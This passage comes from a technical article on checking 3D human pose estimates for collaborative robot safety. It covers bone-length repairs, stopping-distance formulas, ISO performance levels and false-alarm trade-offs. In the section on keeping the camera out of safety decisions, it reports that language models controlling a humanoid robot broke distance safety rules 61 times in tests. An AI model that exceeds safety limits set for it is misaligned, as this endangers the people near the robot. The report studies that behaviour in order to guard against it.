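Requiring three poses instead of 50 cut the share of invalid buffers by 24 per cent and raised the mean error by 1.9 per cent. The gain was modest, so the rejected frames must have come in long runs, which invalidate a buffer under either requirement. If they had been scattered at random, as in the 5 per cent example, the share of invalid buffers would have fallen from 92 to 14 per cent.

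Even with the looser requirement, the system had no valid new forecast in a quarter of the frames. Much of this was deliberate, because Thumm and colleagues set the monitors to flag about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs. Reusing a forecast weakens the statistical guarantee, because they calibrated the safety margins only on fresh forecasts. They argue that an old forecast is more likely to resemble the calibration data than a pose from a strange image.

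The system takes a median of 66 milliseconds per frame, but frames arrive every 40 milliseconds, so it would have to skip frames or process several at once to keep up. The median also sets no limit on how long the slowest frame takes. The method assumes exactly one person is in view and treats an empty image as an alarm, so it does not yet cover workers entering or leaving the cell.

Thumm and colleagues do not say in how many trials the real robot stopped in time. Thirty successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of failure is below 10 per cent.

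### Repairing a pose with known bone lengths

The earlier arm example shows when a repair can work. With the elbow at the origin, the network put the wrist at (24, 10, 30) instead of (24, 10, 0), which stretched the 26 cm forearm. One possible repair keeps the wrist's position in the image and calculates its depth from the known length:

$$z = \pm\sqrt{26^2 - 24^2 - 10^2} = 0$$

This repair gives exactly the right answer. Another repair shortens the forearm to 26 cm along its estimated direction, which puts the wrist at (15.7, 6.5, 19.6), still 21.6 cm from its true position. Both repaired forearms pass the length rule.

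The depth calculation works because only the depth was wrong. If the wrist's first coordinate is also wrong, at 22 instead of 24, the same formula gives a depth of plus or minus 9.6 cm. When a limb lies almost flat across the camera's view, a 2 cm error in the image causes an error of almost 10 cm in depth.

Kwok and colleagues use the depth calculation to repair whole arms. They take the wrist's depth from the camera because the wrist is usually the joint closest to it, then calculate the elbow's depth and then the shoulder's. Each calculation has two solutions, so there are four possible arm poses. The program chooses mainly by how close each one is to the filtered pose and to the previous frame.

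In the movement that hid the shoulder for longer, this reduced the left shoulder's depth error from 28.5 to 5.2 cm. In the other movement, the shoulder's error fell from 34.9 to 3.3 cm, but the left elbow's fell only from 11.2 to 8.3 cm. The repaired arm's length stayed constant, although it varied by up to 4 cm in the marker-based measurements. When Kwok and colleagues applied settings tuned on the shorter occlusion to the longer one, the shoulder's depth error rose to 23 cm. A length rule would have accepted these poses too, because the method fixes the arm's length.

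Leuthold and colleagues repair the whole body and learn each person's proportions as they go. For every frame, their program searches for the joint positions *X* that minimise a weighted sum of four penalties:

$$J(X) = w_W J_W + w_S J_S + w_B J_B + w_M J_M$$

$J_W$ grows when the limbs point in different directions from those in BlazePose's 3D output, and $J_S$ grows when a joint leaves the line of sight through its 2D keypoint. $J_B$ penalises departures from the person's learned bone proportions, and $J_M$ does the same for the trunk, with an adjustment for raised arms. The search starts from the previous frame's result.

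A Kalman filter updates the learned proportions, giving more weight to measurements taken when the limb is clearly visible and nearly parallel to the image plane.

The team tested the method on 25 people doing seven physiotherapy exercises, with motion capture as the reference. The mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) fell from 100.3 to 91.0 mm, a reduction of 9.3 per cent. The published figure is 10.2 per cent, which matches the improvement divided by the corrected error. The average angle error fell from 12.3 to 10.6 degrees, below the 12-degree limit. Reusing the proportions learned from a person's previous video helped very little, since the MPJPE was 91.6 mm without it.

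The repair reduced the variance of the bone lengths by 94 per cent, from 370 to 21 mm², which removed nearly all the evidence that a length rule relies on. However, it reduced the position error by less than a tenth.

The learned proportions also included some of BlazePose's bias. Forearms were 8 per cent longer than their starting values and shins 7 per cent longer, because BlazePose often estimates that these limbs are tilted when they are not. The spine was 11 per cent shorter because BlazePose underestimates how far people lean. Leuthold and colleagues note that a program cannot easily tell such a bias from a person's unusual proportions. A monitor that took its limits from these learned values would treat the bias as part of that person's anatomy.

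### Errors hidden by fitting

In *CPU Optimization of a Monocular 3D Biomechanics Pipeline for Low-Resource Deployment*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared two versions of a program that locates 3D keypoints in video and fits a jointed body model to them. To make the program run faster on ordinary computers, they replaced the original keypoint model with a separate person detector and a pose estimator that works on the cropped image. They also gave the fitting step fewer iterations.

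The keypoints from the two versions differed by 433.5 mm on average. After fitting, the poses differed by 16.5 mm in one recording of a runner and by 9.4 mm on average over five recordings. Zhang and Zhao conclude that the fitting step absorbed the difference.

Zhang and Zhao did not isolate the cause of the difference, and they had left the network's core weights unchanged. A different origin or distance from the camera could shift every keypoint by 43 cm without changing the pose. This seems more likely than a real difference in the estimated posture, since the fitted joint angles differed by less than half a degree. They also did not compare either version with the runner's true positions, so both could share the same error.

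The comparison shows that a monitor that checks only the fitted pose could miss a large change earlier in the program, whether or not that change was harmful. It is not evidence that fitting can correct a pose that is 43 cm wrong.

A monitor should therefore check the pose before any repair or smoothing. Leuthold and colleagues' program smooths BlazePose's output first, which would shrink a one-frame jump that a movement rule could have caught.

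Checking the pose again after a repair helps find failed repairs. Kwok and colleagues also tested a method that searches for the best arm position under fixed-length constraints. When the search reached its iteration limit, arm lengths still varied by up to 3.9 cm.

A large repair is another warning sign, although its size does not show how much error remains. In the arm example, the repair that moved the wrist 30 cm was exactly right, while the one that moved it 13.7 cm left it 21.6 cm off. A system that cannot tell these cases apart should reject any repair larger than a few centimetres.

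### Acting on the more dangerous possibility

When several poses fit the evidence and the system cannot tell which is right, it can act as if the most dangerous one were true. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this idea in simulated driving in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They trained a network to predict which true situations, such as a range of distances to the car in front, could have produced each camera estimate. The controller then responded to the riskiest of these.

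The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The new method kept the car safe in 33 of them (73 per cent), and the corrected scenarios took only 2.8 per cent longer to complete on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the method failed in the other 12 because the predicted set did not always contain the true situation.

A robot could treat a depth reflection in the same way. If a worker's wrist could be at either of two depths 36 cm apart, the robot would use the position closer to itself. A coaching app has no safer position to assume, because correcting a good squat and approving a bad one are both harmful. It should therefore withhold its advice.

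### What a stop has to achieve

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. The distance it needs depends on how far both can move before the robot is at rest. Bajrami and colleagues give this formula for the radius of the stopping zone in their two factory cells:

$$R \ge v\,t_r + v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

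Here *v* is the robot's speed, *a* its braking deceleration, $v_h$ the person's speed and $t_r$ the safety system's reaction time. *C* allows for measurement error and for how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and *C* is 0.2 m. The radius is then 1.56 m. A pose system adds to the reaction time because it waits up to 40 milliseconds for a frame and takes 66 milliseconds to process it, which increases the radius by up to 28 cm. If the monitor waits for three flagged frames in a row, the extra 80 milliseconds add another 21 cm.

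ISO 13855 is the international standard for these distances. The 2024 edition sets the person's speed at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for the hands and arms, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. The response time runs from detection to standstill. An engineer who measures it must use the slowest of ten measurements, not the median.

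Schlosser explains that the standards also require a known worst-case measurement error. Pose estimators do not provide one. Anatomical rules can exclude some large errors, but a reflected forearm passes them even though its wrist is 36 cm from the true position. Unless another sensor rules this out, *C* must include at least 36 cm. No value of *C* accounts for a person whom the estimator misses altogether.

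### Fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Level d covers average rates from one dangerous failure per 10 million hours up to, but not including, one per million hours.

The standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, used to require level d for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 editions largely dropped this rule and instead list a default level for each function. The default is level d for a protective stop, which safety sensors trigger, and level c for an emergency stop. Designers can choose a different level if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. Part 2 now covers speed and separation monitoring, which used to have its own technical specification. The European Union recognised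 the new editions under its machinery law on 7 September 2026.

Designers must also describe each safety function in writing. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, the description must include the triggering event, the reaction that leads to a safe state and the required performance level. For a pose monitor, the trigger could be "no accepted pose for 0.4 seconds", the reaction could be a protective stop and the required level could be performance level d.

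How good would such a monitor have to be? Suppose the estimator is wrong in 1 per cent of frames and each error lasts ten frames. At 25 frames a second, that makes 90 separate errors an hour. If a worker is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, the figure that Thumm and colleagues use in their simulation, 3.45 of the errors occur during that time. Suppose also that one in 100 of these would lead to a dangerous contact if nothing caught it. Without a monitor, there would be 0.0345 dangerous contacts an hour, or one every 29 hours. To bring this down to 10⁻⁶, the monitor needs a sensitivity of:

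$$1 - \frac{10^{-6}}{0.0345} = 0.99997$$

It may therefore miss only about 3 in 100,000 of these errors. With the 82.6 per cent sensitivity from the Nagoya simulation, a dangerous contact would still occur every 167 hours.

To show 99.997 per cent sensitivity with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 103,000 independent dangerous errors without missing one. At 0.0345 such errors an hour, collecting them would take three million hours, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. Different assumptions about the estimator change the sensitivity the monitor needs but not the time needed to demonstrate it, because the target for the whole system is still 10⁻⁶ per hour.

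If two checks each catch 99.5 per cent of dangerous errors and fail independently, only 2.5 in 100,000 get past both. About 600 errors would be enough to test each check on its own. But glare or an unusual posture can make both fail at once, and showing that this almost never happens takes roughly as much data as testing the pair together.

Thumm and colleagues used simulation to get around the shortage of data. They placed the 1.3 per cent of test forecasts that had at least one miss at random positions around a simulated robot, 265 billion times in all, and counted the cases in which the person touched the robot although the controller had judged its path to be safe. There were four. With 900,000 safety checks an hour, the rate of dangerous failures is:

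$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times \frac{4}{2.65 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

Allowing for chance at 99.999 per cent confidence raises this to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just inside the range for level d.

This bound applies to the simulated conditions. The failed forecasts came from recordings of a single test person, and Thumm and colleagues removed any movement faster than 2 m/s. If a worker spent 23 minutes an hour in the robot's path instead of 2.3, the rate could be about ten times as high and miss the target. Level d also requires suitable hardware and protection against software faults. The pose system has only one channel and no backup, so Thumm and colleagues describe the bound as necessary but not sufficient.

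### Keeping the camera out of the safety decision

Designers need not prove such figures for a pose camera if the robot's safety does not depend on the camera. In the factory cells of Bajrami and colleagues, for example, a laser scanner triggers the stops.

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) aim for the same independence in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a study of a humanoid robot controlled by a language model. They state that no safety rule depends on the accuracy of the robot's depth camera, because the camera has no safety rating. If the camera disconnects, the robot must stop.

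But two of the study's five rules do depend on the camera's accuracy. The robot must slow to 30 per cent of its top speed when a person is within 1 m and stop when the person is within 0.5 m, and the same camera supplies the distance. In tests using simulated readings with errors of up to 0.1 m, cloud-based language models broke the rules 61 times. In three of those cases, the robot's behaviour met the rules at the measured distance but not at the true distance. The rule about disconnection does not protect people from such errors because it covers only missing measurements. Adding 0.1 m to the distance limits would have prevented these three violations.

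### Availability and needless stops

Stopping the robot keeps it safe but also prevents it from working. If each stop and restart takes 20 seconds, six needless stops an hour reduce availability to 97 per cent, and 60 reduce it to 67 per cent. A false alarm that only discards a frame loses 40 milliseconds.

The size of the stopping zone involves a similar trade-off. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small zone causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. Bajrami and colleagues replayed several shifts of recorded movements against each possible zone and added up the time lost to stops and to lower speed. For example, if a large zone causes 15 stops an hour at 20 seconds each, the robot loses 300 seconds. If a smaller zone causes three stops but makes the robot 5 per cent slower, the robot loses 60 + 180 = 240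 seconds, so the smaller zone is better. With only five passers-by an hour, the robot would lose 100 seconds with the large zone, which would then be better.

In one of the factory cells, this method reduced the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 m. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent.

In the system of Thumm and colleagues, the trade-off appears in the size of the spheres that the robot must avoid:

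| How the system sizes the spheres | Bound on dangerous failures per hour | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate factor for each joint and frame | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 m³ | 0.65 m³ |
| One factor for the whole forecast | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.41 m³ | 6.35 m³ |
| A constant speed of 2 m/s, as in ISO 13855 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.69 m³ | 3.24 m³ |

Using one factor for the whole forecast makes the bound 50 times lower. But in the worst 5 per cent of cases, each sphere then takes up more than 6 cubic metres, large enough to stop the robot in many cells.

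Frequent needless stops can also make a system less safe by changing how people behave. Workers who see the robot stop for no visible reason may restart it without looking or find a way to disable the monitor. They may also misuse controls such as the emergency stop. According to IBF Solutions, the new robot standards require a separate function for normal stops, partly to reduce that misuse. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse of this kind.

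A system can avoid many needless stops by matching its response to the spare distance. With the figures used earlier, when a worker's nearest hand is 2 m away, the robot can discard flagged poses for 0.4 seconds before it has to stop, so a brief false alarm doesn't interrupt work. At 1.2 m there is no spare distance, so the robot has to stop at the first flagged frame. Most false alarms would then not stop the robot while the worker is far away, and the remaining stops would happen when the worker is close enough to see a reason for them.
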